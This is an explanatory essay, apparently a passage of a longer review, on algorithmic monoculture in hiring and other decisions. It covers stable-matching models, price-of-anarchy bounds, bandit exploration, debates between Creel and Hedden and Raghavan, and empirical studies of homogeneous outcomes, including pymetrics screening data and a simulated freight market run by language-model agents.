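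Peng and Garg look for a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to their match. In their model, a stable matching is set by one cutoff score that is the same at every firm, and each applicant goes to her favourite among the firms where her score is above it. She gets a job in a monoculture if her single score is above the cutoff, and in a polyculture if her highest score is. Applicants have more chances to score above the cutoff in a polyculture, so it must be higher there to fill the same number of jobs.

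If the noise in applicants' scores is normal, ranking them by the highest of many scores puts them close to the order of their true values. This is because the highest of many draws varies much less than a single draw. With a standard deviation of 1 for one draw, the highest of 100 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.43, so luck raises every applicant's highest score by roughly the same amount.

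Suppose Alice's true value is higher than Bob's by one standard deviation of the noise. With one shared score, Bob outscores her 24% of the time. If ten firms score them separately, his highest score beats hers about 11% of the time, and with 100 firms about 5%. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the chance that Bob gets a job and Alice doesn't approaches zero. In the limit, only the best applicants get jobs, even though the firms share no information. In a monoculture, adding firms doesn't change the quality of those hired. So with enough firms, a polyculture does better even if each firm's own judgment is much noisier than the shared model.

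The proof requires the noise to have thin tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare (roughly, rarer than under an exponential distribution). With heavy tails, the result reverses. If the noise follows a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values, and Alice is again worth one unit more than Bob, he beats her 35% of the time with one shared score and about 49% of the time with 100 separate scores. The highest of the 100 scores depends almost entirely on who got the largest upward error. In follow-up work, Peng and Garg show that in the limit a polyculture with heavy-tailed noise hires at random. A market of evaluators who are usually sensible but occasionally wildly wrong would end up hiring people whom one of them had greatly overrated.

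Peng and Garg also tested the prediction with trained models, using US census survey data from Texas. They treated 13,593 people as applicants to five firms with 1,000 places each, and counted a hire as good if the person's income was above a threshold. They trained 45 simple models, each using a different pair of the ten available features, and kept the 20 most accurate. From these they drew 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy. In 47 of the 50 sets, giving each firm a different model produced better hires than having all five share any one of the set's models. In California this happened in only 19 sets, although in 44 sets using different models beat the average result of sharing one.

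The California result matters because Peng and Garg suggest the errors there may not meet their condition on the noise. The models were also unusually varied, since each used only two of the ten features. Commercial models trained on similar data would probably agree more, so using several would help less.

### Why hired applicants do better under monoculture

In the same model, a monoculture is better for the applicants who get jobs. An applicant whose score clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at every firm, so everyone hired gets their first choice.

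Suppose ten firms have places for half of the applicants, and the applicants are all equally good. In a monoculture, half of them get jobs, all at their favourite firm. In a polyculture, each firm independently makes offers to 6.7% of applicants, so that 50% (1 − 0.933¹⁰) get at least one offer. Only 6.7%, rather than 50%, get their first choice, and the other people hired go to a firm lower on their list. Similarly, research on school admissions had found that giving each pupil one lottery number for all schools puts more pupils in their first-choice school than running a separate lottery at each.

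Peng and Garg prove that every applicant is at least as likely to get her first choice under monoculture. But some strong applicants are less likely to get any job, because a single bad score can shut them out. Whether such an applicant would prefer monoculture depends on how she feels about risk.

Some people can afford to send more applications than others. In a polyculture, each extra application gives them another chance at a lucky score, but in a monoculture it gets the same score again. This inequality therefore lowers the quality of hires more in a polyculture. The effect matters for US college admissions, where applicants who sent 15 or more applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

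### How much firms can lose if they choose freely

The firms in Peng and Garg's monoculture must use the shared score. If they could choose, some might go back to their own judgment, which would limit the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the damage when firms can choose. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the two-firm model is by Jon Kleinberg.) In the paper's model, each firm hires one person and picks from a list of ranking methods, some shared and some private. The paper compares the firms' best possible combined result with their result in the worst equilibrium, a situation in which no firm would gain by switching methods on its own. It proves that the ratio of the two, which economists call the price of anarchy, is at most 2 for any number of firms and methods.

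The proof compares each firm's hire in the best arrangement with the equilibrium, where an earlier firm may already have hired that candidate. If the candidates already hired by earlier firms account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium is worth at least half of it too, since it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from candidates who are still available when the firm's turn comes. Each firm that hires one of these candidates in the best arrangement could switch to the method it uses there and would get, on average, someone at least as good. In an equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so these firms must already be getting at least that much.

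For this to work, the candidates' values can't be negative, which excludes the cases where Kleinberg and Raghavan found a total that changed sign. The methods must also be stochastically consistent. This means that if two candidates hold two given places in a ranking, the better one is at least as likely to hold the higher place. The Mallows model and scores with normal or Laplace noise both satisfy this. If a method is biased against some people, it may not. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker bound,

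1 + 1 ÷ (1 − δ)²

which applies if the right order is always at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one. With δ = 0.2 the firms can lose a factor of at most about 2.6, and with δ = 0.5 a factor of 5. If there is no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

The bound of 2 can't be improved, but the example that proves this is contrived. Suppose there are 100 firms and 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, one worth 1, another worth 0.98 and the rest worth nothing. The first shared method always ranks the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. The second puts the two good candidates somewhere in the top 100. If every firm uses the second method, the firms hire the top 100 candidates and get 1.98 in total. If every firm uses the first, they get almost exactly 1 in total, and no firm gains by switching alone. Both methods are shared, so the loss comes from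 all the firms using the worse one. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cat, the best arrangement is only about 1% better than the equilibrium.

Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) go further in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*. They prove that, in their hiring model, the loss from firms pursuing their own interests vanishes as the number of firms grows, or as the share of candidates each firm can hire shrinks to zero.

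These results are reassuring about firms' incentives, but they compare the outcome only with the best that the available methods could have achieved. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that those methods are independent of one another. If every vendor builds on the same base model, firms may have no independent method to switch to, and a price of anarchy close to 1 would then only mean that their choices are nearly as good as a poor set of options allows. The bound also concerns total quality, so it doesn't address Creel's complaint about who gets shut out.

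### What a model never finds out

The comparisons so far cover a single round of decisions. Over time there is another possible harm, because a model doesn't learn whether it was wrong about the cases it passes over. If the first few recruiters scroll past a candidate's profile on a hiring platform, the platform may rate her as weak and stop showing her, so it gets no evidence that could correct the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject most objections to monoculture but think this one is perhaps the most compelling.

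They study it as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and sees only the result of the option chosen. Exploitation means choosing what looks best now, and exploration means trying an uncertain option to learn about it. A greedy chooser only exploits. Hedden and Raghavan think greedy choice fairly describes many systems that serve individual users, since nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse just to inform later customers.

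A greedy chooser can get stuck on a poor option permanently after a little bad luck. Suppose a good option succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 40%. If someone tries each once, there is a 16% chance that the good option fails and the poor one succeeds. The good option's average is then 0, while the poor one's will always stay above 0, so the greedy chooser never goes back to the good option. Five firms that share this evidence all get stuck. If each had made its own first trials, the chance of all five getting stuck in this way would be 0.16⁵, or about 0.01%.

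Hedden and Raghavan simulated a choice between two options over 1,000 rounds. They drew each option's success rate at random from a distribution centred on 50%. In the monoculture, every chooser saw all the earlier results. In the polyculture, choosers were split into groups and saw only their own group's results, plus a few initial trials that everyone saw. A simulation failed if someone who could see all the results at the end would not pick the better option. The polyculture failed less often regardless of the number of initial trials, and having more groups reduced failures further.

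They also prove that this holds for any two success rates if the process runs long enough. For given initial trials, suppose a single shared history has a probability *w* of settling permanently on the worse option. Then *k* groups with separate histories all do so with probability *wᵏ*, which is about 0.03% for five groups when *w* = 20%. If even one group settles on the better option, the combined results will eventually show that it is better. If the initial trials are as misleading as those in the 60–40 example, *w* is 1, and separate groups that all start from those trials don't help.

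In hiring, the number of places is fixed, so firms can't all hire the top candidate, and some exploration happens even in a monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran a second simulation, with 100 candidates, 200 rounds and various numbers of firms, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In each round, the firms took turns hiring the remaining candidate they rated highest, and then every firm saw how all the hires had performed. For every number of firms they tried, the polyculture made better hires over the whole period, and its results led to fewer mistakes in identifying the best candidates.

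This simulation is weaker evidence about exploration than the first. Every firm in the polyculture started with its own five trials of each candidate, while the firms in the monoculture all started with the same five. With ten firms, the polyculture had 50 trials of each candidate before anyone hired, and the monoculture had five. When Hedden and Raghavan gave all the firms the same estimates, based on the pooled trials, the firms made better hires than the polyculture and identified the best candidates about as well. Much of the polyculture's advantage in this simulation therefore probably came from starting with more information.

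Real systems also explore more than the greedy model assumes. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some results that they rate lower, to learn about them. Varied users help too, because those who have unusual tastes or ignore the recommendations try options the system would have neglected. As an example of exploration in hiring, Hedden and Raghavan cite a study at a Fortune 500 company in which an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates it was less certain about chose a more diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates.

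The exploration argument applies to refusals better than the hiring models do, though this is an inference. Unlike hiring, refusals involve no fixed number of places to fill, so a shared model never has to accept requests it would otherwise decline. The exploration argument fits because refusing a request gives little evidence about whether it was harmless.

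## The view that monoculture does less harm than its critics say

Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate groups of choosers can learn more than one large group can, but they find most of the case against monoculture unconvincing. Much of their paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, is a reply to Creel, starting with the number of jobs.

### The same number go without

Hedden and Raghavan point out that rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all when each firm has a fixed number of jobs to fill. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate on the shared list, the runner-up is at the top for the second firm. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs and the firms fill them all, ten people are left without a job, whatever software the firms use.

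A candidate's risk of ending up without a job can be the same whether firms share a ranking or use separate ones, even though separate rankings seem to give each person extra chances. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, apply to two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 chooses first, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job in the two of six possible orders that put C last, a risk of one in three. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs. C goes without a job in the six pairs where Firm 1 puts A first and Firm 2 puts B above C, and in the six where Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C. That makes 12 of 36, which is also one in three.

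C loses in 12 of the 36 pairs. Both firms rank C last in four of those, and in the other eight at least one firm ranks C higher. For example, if Firm 1's ranking is A, C, B and Firm 2's is B, C, A, the firms hire A and B, even though C comes second on both lists.

Polyculture would leave fewer people without work only if it created more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan think people unknowingly assume that it does when they imagine every firm hiring anyone above a fixed score. Without evidence for that assumption, they expect unemployment to be about the same under monoculture and polyculture. They allow one small exception, that firms competing for the same few candidates may leave some posts unfilled.

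### Excluded groups

Monoculture may change who goes without a job even if it doesn't change how many people do. It would be especially worrying if it were more likely to shut out everyone of a certain race or gender. Suppose that ten of the 100 candidates belong to one minority. With a shared ranking, all ten miss out only if they fill the bottom ten places. With 90 separate rankings, it is far less likely that every firm would put them there, but they can miss out without that happening. A person can come second on all 90 lists and still go without if each firm puts a different candidate first.

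If we know nothing about the algorithms and treat their rankings as random, any ten people are as likely as any other ten to be the ones without jobs. The chance that they are this particular minority is about one in 17 trillion, whether employers share one algorithm or use separate ones. With more information, either arrangement could be the one more likely to shut out a whole group. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to shut out a whole group, while separate ones may not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but separate ones still might by chance. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that none of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others.

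The argument is sound, but total exclusion of a group is much more extreme than the outcomes discrimination law usually deals with. In the US, regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is under 80% of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Suppose a tool cuts one group's selection rate to 70% of everyone else's. If every firm uses it, the group is at 70% across the market. If only one firm in ten uses it and the others have unbiased tools, the group is at about 97%. Separate tools lose this advantage if they are all biased against the same group, so the advantage depends on how much vendors' biases overlap, which we can't learn from the examples with random rankings.

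### Finding discrimination in one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan think a shared algorithm might make discrimination easier to find and correct. When firms share an algorithm, hiring outcomes follow directly from one ranking, which an auditor can examine. In a polyculture, outcomes depend on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire, so it is harder to tell what caused a disparity or what to change.

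Researchers at pymetrics, the hiring vendor in Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 study, had compared selection rates across all its clients' applications and found no gap large enough to concern regulators. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap overall. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when they analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a large and statistically significant gap that disadvantaged Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Overall rates can hide such gaps completely. If software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals for men and women might still match.

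So the vendor held records that no single employer could have assembled, but its analysis missed the problem because it pooled them. Audits of hiring software under New York City's official guidance appear to pool employers' data in the same way. Outsiders also rarely get to see such data. Bommasani and colleagues worked under a non-disclosure agreement and doubt that other vendors will volunteer theirs, so they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. The vendor trained a separate model for each client, and one model used by all clients might be easier to audit. Even so, a shared system makes discrimination easier to find only if someone with access checks each job separately.

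### Chances, and the same people every year

Hedden and Raghavan reply to the argument that polyculture is fairer because it gives more people some chance of a job, even if no more of them get one. They say polyculture needn't involve chance, because the firms' rankings and hiring order determine the result. Changing the order can change who gets a job. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B, then B goes without a job when Firm 1 chooses first, and C does when Firm 2 chooses first. But the order matters in only six of the 36 pairs of rankings in their example, so it adds less variety than one might expect. A shared system can also involve chance, since firms often experiment with their algorithms and some algorithms give different results on different runs.

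Another version of the objection is that monoculture keeps the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that every job lasts one year, after which everyone reapplies. If the rankings never change, a shared ranking leaves the same people out each time. But they argue that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, and a shared ranking that puts different people at the bottom leaves different people without jobs. This isn't guaranteed with separate rankings. Suppose two firms, each with one job, rank the same three candidates. Firm 1 ranks them A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. If both rankings reverse the next year, A and C get the jobs again and B misses out both times.

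Another argument is that if polyculture judges people more accurately, its verdicts should also be more consistent, because accurate verdicts change only when people do. So polyculture might even produce more inequality over time.

This is a good reply to someone who objects to inequality itself, but Creel objects to repeated mistakes. Her abstract for a 2025 talk in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* describes someone who encounters the same model and "might be wrongly rejected again and again". If an accurate polyculture passes over the same person every year, other candidates are probably stronger, whereas a shared model may be repeating one error.

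Letting the algorithm respond to recent job performance may also make such an error last longer, because only people with jobs have recent performance to show. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that people who have been unemployed for longer are less likely to get interviews, and that long unemployment drains savings, damages health and leads some people to stop looking. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) treats repeated denial over time as an injustice in its own right, alongside simultaneous rejection by many decision-makers, and argues that some randomness would help with both. The toy model leaves out the effect of one year's result on the next year's ranking, so it understates how long a shared mistake could last.

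### Effort and gaming

Hedden and Raghavan also dispute the objection that monoculture might give people too little control over their prospects. A rejected applicant can normally improve her application and try the next firm, but critics say this is pointless if that firm relies on the score she has already received. Hedden and Raghavan regard this picture as a caricature, since a sensible shared algorithm would take account of education and other things people can change. They add that the extra control people have under polyculture mostly helps those who can submit more applications, as in Peng and Garg's model.

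The strict version of monoculture is not just hypothetical, since the vendor pymetrics works in a way that is close to it. Bommasani and colleagues report that pymetrics stores the results of its assessment games and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who has a bad afternoon therefore takes the same results to every client of the vendor for most of a year, and a new qualification would not change them. The vendor chose to run the system this way and could let people play again sooner.

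The opposite worry is that monoculture makes it too easy for candidates to game the system by raising their scores without becoming better candidates. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and under monoculture everyone aims at the same one. Suppose a trick adds ten points to one firm's test and nothing to others, while real study adds three points to every test. If all firms use the first test, the trick adds more than study. If they use five different tests, study helps at every firm and the trick at only one, but someone who needs only one job might still do better to use the trick and apply to the firm where it works. If all firms use the average of the five tests, the trick adds two points and study adds three, so study is the better choice. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that a simple monoculture is easy to game, but that one built from several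 models might be harder to game than polyculture.

They end with an example in which monoculture helps some people and hurts others. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT admissions test and half accept only the ACT, and then all colleges start to accept both. A student who can prepare for only one test can now apply everywhere. But a student who would have prepared for both loses an advantage, because she used to compete in two smaller pools and now faces every other applicant at every college. It is hard to say whether students as a whole have more or less control.

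### One ensemble for every firm

Hedden and Raghavan take the information argument against monoculture more seriously, but it assumes that the shared algorithm is no better than the separate ones it replaces. A vendor could combine the separate algorithms into one, called an ensemble, for every firm to use. In principle, an ensemble can always do at least as well as polyculture, because it could calculate whom the separate firms would have hired and recommend those people.

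Hedden and Raghavan tested this with simulations of 1,000 candidates, whose true values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of each candidate, equal to the true value plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the polyculture, each firm had its own estimate with an independent error of the same size. In the ensemble monoculture, every firm saw the average of the polyculture's estimates. In one version of the simulation, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, firms with ten jobs each made offers at the same time. In both versions, and for every number of firms they tried, the ensemble monoculture led to the best hires, with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture further back.

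The ensemble does better because it uses every firm's estimate in each decision, while a firm in the polyculture uses only its own. With ten firms whose errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16. If half of the variance in each firm's error is common to all ten, averaging reduces the typical error only to about 0.37.

Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that errors are independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent, and different algorithms often learn from the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Creel, by contrast, assumes in a seminar abstract that human mistakes typically differ from person to person. If errors are correlated, as Hedden and Raghavan suspect, both polyculture and the ensemble lose some of their advantage over an ordinary shared model.

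They also doubt that such an ensemble is practical. To combine the judgments of hiring managers at many firms, a vendor would have to ask each manager about each candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Data are also expensive. If one algorithm uses a personality test and another uses social media posts, the second source may add so little to the first that a central designer wouldn't pay for both. The ensemble may also raise legal problems, since competing employers are legally expected to keep some of their practices separate. Bommasani and colleagues warn that pooling data through one vendor could weaken competition for workers.

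Hedden and Raghavan argue that competition should limit the damage. If a shared algorithm neglects useful information, a firm can collect that information and hire the good candidates its rivals overlook. They cite Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that firms that choose freely lose at most half of the best possible total. But collecting the information pays only if the firm finds enough good people to cover the cost. If the shared model misjudges one qualified applicant in a thousand, no firm has much reason to build a second system to find her. Competition therefore protects better against poor hiring overall than against the exclusion of a few people.

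### Hiring with a human stage

All of these arguments concern hiring decided entirely by algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan chose this setting because it is the extreme case of monoculture, and they reason that if it is fairly harmless, milder cases probably are too. This doesn't follow for the résumé screening that Creel writes about, because the number of people who pass a screen need not be fixed even when the number of jobs is.

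Bommasani and colleagues followed pymetrics's usual method and counted an applicant as recommended if her score was above 0.5, however many others also passed. About 42% of applications failed. If two firms used the same model at that failure rate, 42% of people would fail both screens, compared with about 17% if the screens were independent. So at the screening stage a shared model does shut more people out, and the counting argument doesn't apply.

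Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing the screen matters little without the job, but this holds only if human readers wouldn't change who gets hired. Bommasani and colleagues, who include Creel, emphasise that failing the screen very probably means rejection. The average position in their data had 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all. They also cite research on jobs with fewer applications, in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of the applicants whom the software had ranked in the bottom half. That suggests that people who read the applications often disagree with the software, so a shared screen may well change who gets hired. The pymetrics data can't confirm this, because they contain neither the employers' final decisions nor any measure of how good the applicants were.

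### Awards, drugs and generative AI

In their conclusion, Hedden and Raghavan extend the counting argument to college admissions and lending. Colleges have a fixed number of places, lenders have limited money, and a homeowner can't usually take out two mortgages on one house. They call this a first approximation. It is rougher for lending than for colleges, because a lender that turns down an applicant can put the money into something other than another loan.

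They accept that the argument fails when nothing limits the number of times one person can win. For example, if every film award jury used the same ranking, one actor would win everywhere, and more actors would go without an award. But they expect competition to lead juries to choose differently, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the first one revealed the winners. Similarly, drug companies that share an algorithm wouldn't all pursue the compound it ranks highest, since only one of them could patent it.

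They mention generative AI only briefly, and make the same point about it. People who use it to write or design things want results that are good but also different from their competitors'. This applies to users whose work competes for attention, but not to a user who asks a question and gets a refusal, since she gains nothing from getting a different answer than other people get.

### What a simulated freight market did to a consensus

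These predictions assume that users of a shared model will start to choose differently when their choices conflict. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested a similar assumption with real language models. In its simulation, fifty shippers (companies with goods to move) each had an AI agent that chose among twenty trucking companies each day for thirty days. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each agent ranked three trucking companies, and the load went to the first one with room left that day. Trucking companies with more demand than they could serve raised their prices.

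On the first day, the agents largely agreed. In the main condition, where all fifty agents used an OpenAI model, the most popular carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 agents, depending on the run. For a given set of carriers, the models from all three providers had the same favourite. The three most popular carriers together received 79% of first choices on average.

The agreement then weakened over the first week, and the share of recent first choices that went to the top three carriers settled at about 42%. Random choice would have given 18%, so the market removed much but not all of the concentration. In one run, the favourite's price hit the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Loads that it couldn't take went to other carriers, including newcomers with no customer ratings, which then earned ratings close to their true quality. When Ezaki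 and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended up in much the same position. Limited capacity was therefore the main reason the favourite lost its lead, and prices mainly affected how quickly that happened.

This supports Hedden and Raghavan's view that scarcity leads users of a shared model to make different choices, but the shippers were worse off as a result. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 on the study's scale, and the shippers' gains from trade halved.

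Ezaki and colleagues also ran the simulation with all fifty shippers using one fixed scoring formula instead of the language models. When every shipper could see all twenty carriers, only 23% of loads found a carrier, against about 90% with the language models. The shippers would all have named the same three carriers, and most loads would have failed once those were full. Employers that share a ranking and stop after their first few choices could leave jobs unfilled in the same way. So the counting argument, that the same number of people are without work under both systems, holds only if firms keep going down their lists.

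Mixing the three providers' models among the shippers had no clear effect. The top three carriers' share ended at 41%, against 46% in the comparison runs, a difference that could be due to chance in so few runs. Showing each agent how much room every carrier had left that day cut the final share to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains, because the agents no longer all crowded onto one carrier at the start.

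The market is highly simplified, and the results come from three particular models. Ezaki and colleagues describe the agreement on the first day as an upper bound, because the agents' instructions differed only in a stated priority, such as low cost or reliability, whereas real companies would write their own instructions. But the simulated carriers never tried to influence the agents. A real carrier that knew what the models preferred could tailor its offers to them, which Ezaki and colleagues expect would make the concentration worse.

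## Do people judged by one vendor's models get the same outcome everywhere?

Creel's objection assumes that people who meet one vendor's software at several employers fail at all of them more often than they otherwise would. Hedden and Raghavan reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that they expect unemployment to be much the same whether or not employers share a vendor, but there is still no direct evidence on this. Since 2022, however, a group of researchers that includes Creel has measured how often the same people fail with every decision-maker, first in experiments, then with commercial products, and most recently with real job applications.

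### Two measures of repeated failure

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a ratio, H, which divides the observed rate of failure everywhere by the rate expected if decisions were independent. The same observed rate can therefore be ordinary or alarming, depending on how accurate the models are. Suppose 2% of people fail with all three available models. If each model is wrong 30% of the time, independent errors would make 2.7% of people fail with all three, so 2% is not unusual. If each is wrong 5% of the time, the expected rate is 0.0125%, and 2% is 160 times that.

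In the 2026 hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues set the two rates side by side instead of dividing them. They take everyone who applied to *k* positions and count how many received *t* recommendations:

P_observed(*t*) = (applicants with exactly *t* recommendations) ÷ (all applicants to *k* positions)

The baseline of independence is calculated from each position's selection rate *s*. For systemic rejection, where *t* is 0, it is the denominator of H, written with selection rates instead of rejection rates:

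P_baseline(0) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

For other values of *t* it comes from the Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent attempts with different chances. Suppose Ana applies to three positions that recommend 60%, 50% and 70% of their applicants. If the decisions are independent, her chance of no recommendation is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%, and her chances of one, two and three are 29%, 44% and 21%. Applicants choose different positions, so Bommasani and colleagues calculate these chances for each person and average them. If 15% of people in Ana's situation actually got no recommendation, more people would be rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

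Neither measure accounts for people who would fail everywhere even if deployers didn't share a model, so a result above the baseline doesn't by itself show that sharing one caused it.

### The experiments of 2022

Bommasani and colleagues began with small models they trained themselves. One experiment used 1,000 German credit records and another used a US census survey of 3.6 million people. For the census data, they trained one model to predict whether a person had a job, one to predict how their income compared with the poverty line, and one to predict whether they had health insurance. They counted a systemic failure when all three models were wrong about the same person. They ran the experiment once with all three models trained on the same people and once with each model trained on its own sample from the same population.

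Sharing training data generally raised the number of joint failures but left the error rates almost unchanged. There were exceptions, and the increase shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from one population are nearly interchangeable.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing a base model makes models fail the same people. They built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, adapting some from CLIP, a base model for images, and training others from scratch. They expected the models trained from scratch to fail the same people least often, but those models did so most often. They suspect that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity dataset, while CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so. Results with RoBERTa, a base model for text, came closer to their prediction, but a method that left 99.92% of the base model's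 parameters unchanged still produced about as much homogenization as fine-tuning.

These experiments are weak evidence about hiring software because the models in each group did different tasks, while employers who share a vendor use its software for much the same purpose.

### Commercial systems from rival companies

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an audit of commercial systems from suppliers including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. The audit tested three systems on each of three tasks: recognising emotions in photographs of faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. It covered eleven datasets from 2020 to 2022.

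On every dataset, the three systems all failed together, and all succeeded together, more often than independence predicts. Multiplying their error rates gives the expected rate of joint failure, as these four examples show:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected joint failures | Observed joint failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4 |
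| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Takeaway reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

The systems failed together on half as many takeaway reviews as spoken digits, but the ratio is over four times as high for the reviews because the systems were more accurate on them. On most of the eleven datasets, all the systems failed together about half as often as the best one failed. So when the best system failed, at least one of the other two was right only about half the time.

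These systems came from rival companies, so they provide little evidence about what happens when deployers share a vendor. But they suggest that buying from different vendors protects people much less than it would if the systems' errors were independent. Toups and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data and components are part of the reason, but they couldn't test this because the companies disclose so little about their systems. Because the products serve each user separately, with no fixed number of places, the result should carry over to refusals more easily than results about hiring would, though this is an inference.

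Improvements to the systems did little to reduce the errors they all shared. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system cut its error rate on the takeaway reviews by 2.5 percentage points. Both rivals had also got wrong 36.7% of the reviews it misjudged in 2020, but these made up only 11.6% of the reviews it corrected. It fixed 78 reviews that all three systems had got wrong and introduced 78 new joint failures, so the total didn't change. Across all the improvements in the audit, about 10% of the gains were on cases that both rivals had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the possible gains. Companies have little reason to concentrate on these cases, since they usually can't see where their rivals fail.

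Homogeneous outcomes also occur without any software. Toups and colleagues compared two prominent models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' outcomes were further above the baseline than the models'. But the models' joint failures were 8.2 percentage points above the baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference between skin tones. The study covered only two models and two doctors, so others may not show the same pattern.

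### Four million applications to one vendor

The 2026 study followed real applicants from one employer to another. The vendor pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics builds a model for a position by comparing how at least 50 current employees in that role and random people from its database played its assessment games. Employers influence the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. The models are therefore trained on data from different employees, but they share the vendor's method, its database and at least 12 of its games.

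Most people (84%) applied to only one position that used pymetrics, but more than 500,000 applied to several. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were recommended for none. The rate of systemic rejection was significantly above the baseline for every number of applications.

Bommasani and colleagues give the overall rejection rate as 41.8% in one place and roughly 50% in another. At those rates, if each position decided independently, between 3% and 6% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all four, compared with the observed 10%. For people who applied to ten positions, the figure would be at most 0.1%, compared with the observed 4%. Between four applications and ten, each extra application reduced the observed risk of being rejected everywhere by about 14%,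 while an independent decision would have at least halved it.

The study found 42 models that served more than one employer, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. But very few applicants applied to both employers in such a pair, so most of the excess must come from different models built by one vendor.

Different models could agree this often for at least two reasons. They may give similar weight to the same features of how people play. They also use the same stored game results, so one poor performance could lower someone's score even with quite different models. The published results don't separate these explanations, and the remedy depends on which one applies. If the models are too similar, employers need different models, but if the stored results are unrepresentative, people need a second attempt at the games. The reuse of game results has no obvious counterpart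 in a language model's refusals, since a user can reword a request and try again immediately.

### How the vendor compares with ordinary employers

Bommasani and colleagues needed a comparison with employers that don't all use one vendor. They took it from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies and recorded the callbacks. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as coming from one person. The rates at which these invented people got no callback at all were close to the baseline:

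| Number of applications | Invented applicants | Baseline of independence | Observed rate of no callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 13 | 346 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 16 | 405 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Across all numbers of applications, the observed rates did not differ significantly from the baseline in a statistical test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by one vendor.

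This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so their data largely lack the differences between people that would lead even separate employers to reject the same applicants. Real applicants to pymetrics positions certainly differed. The jobs also differed, since the invented applicants sought only entry-level posts in the United States, while the pymetrics positions were spread around the world and went up to director level. The contrast could therefore come from the shared vendor, from the differences between real people, or from both.

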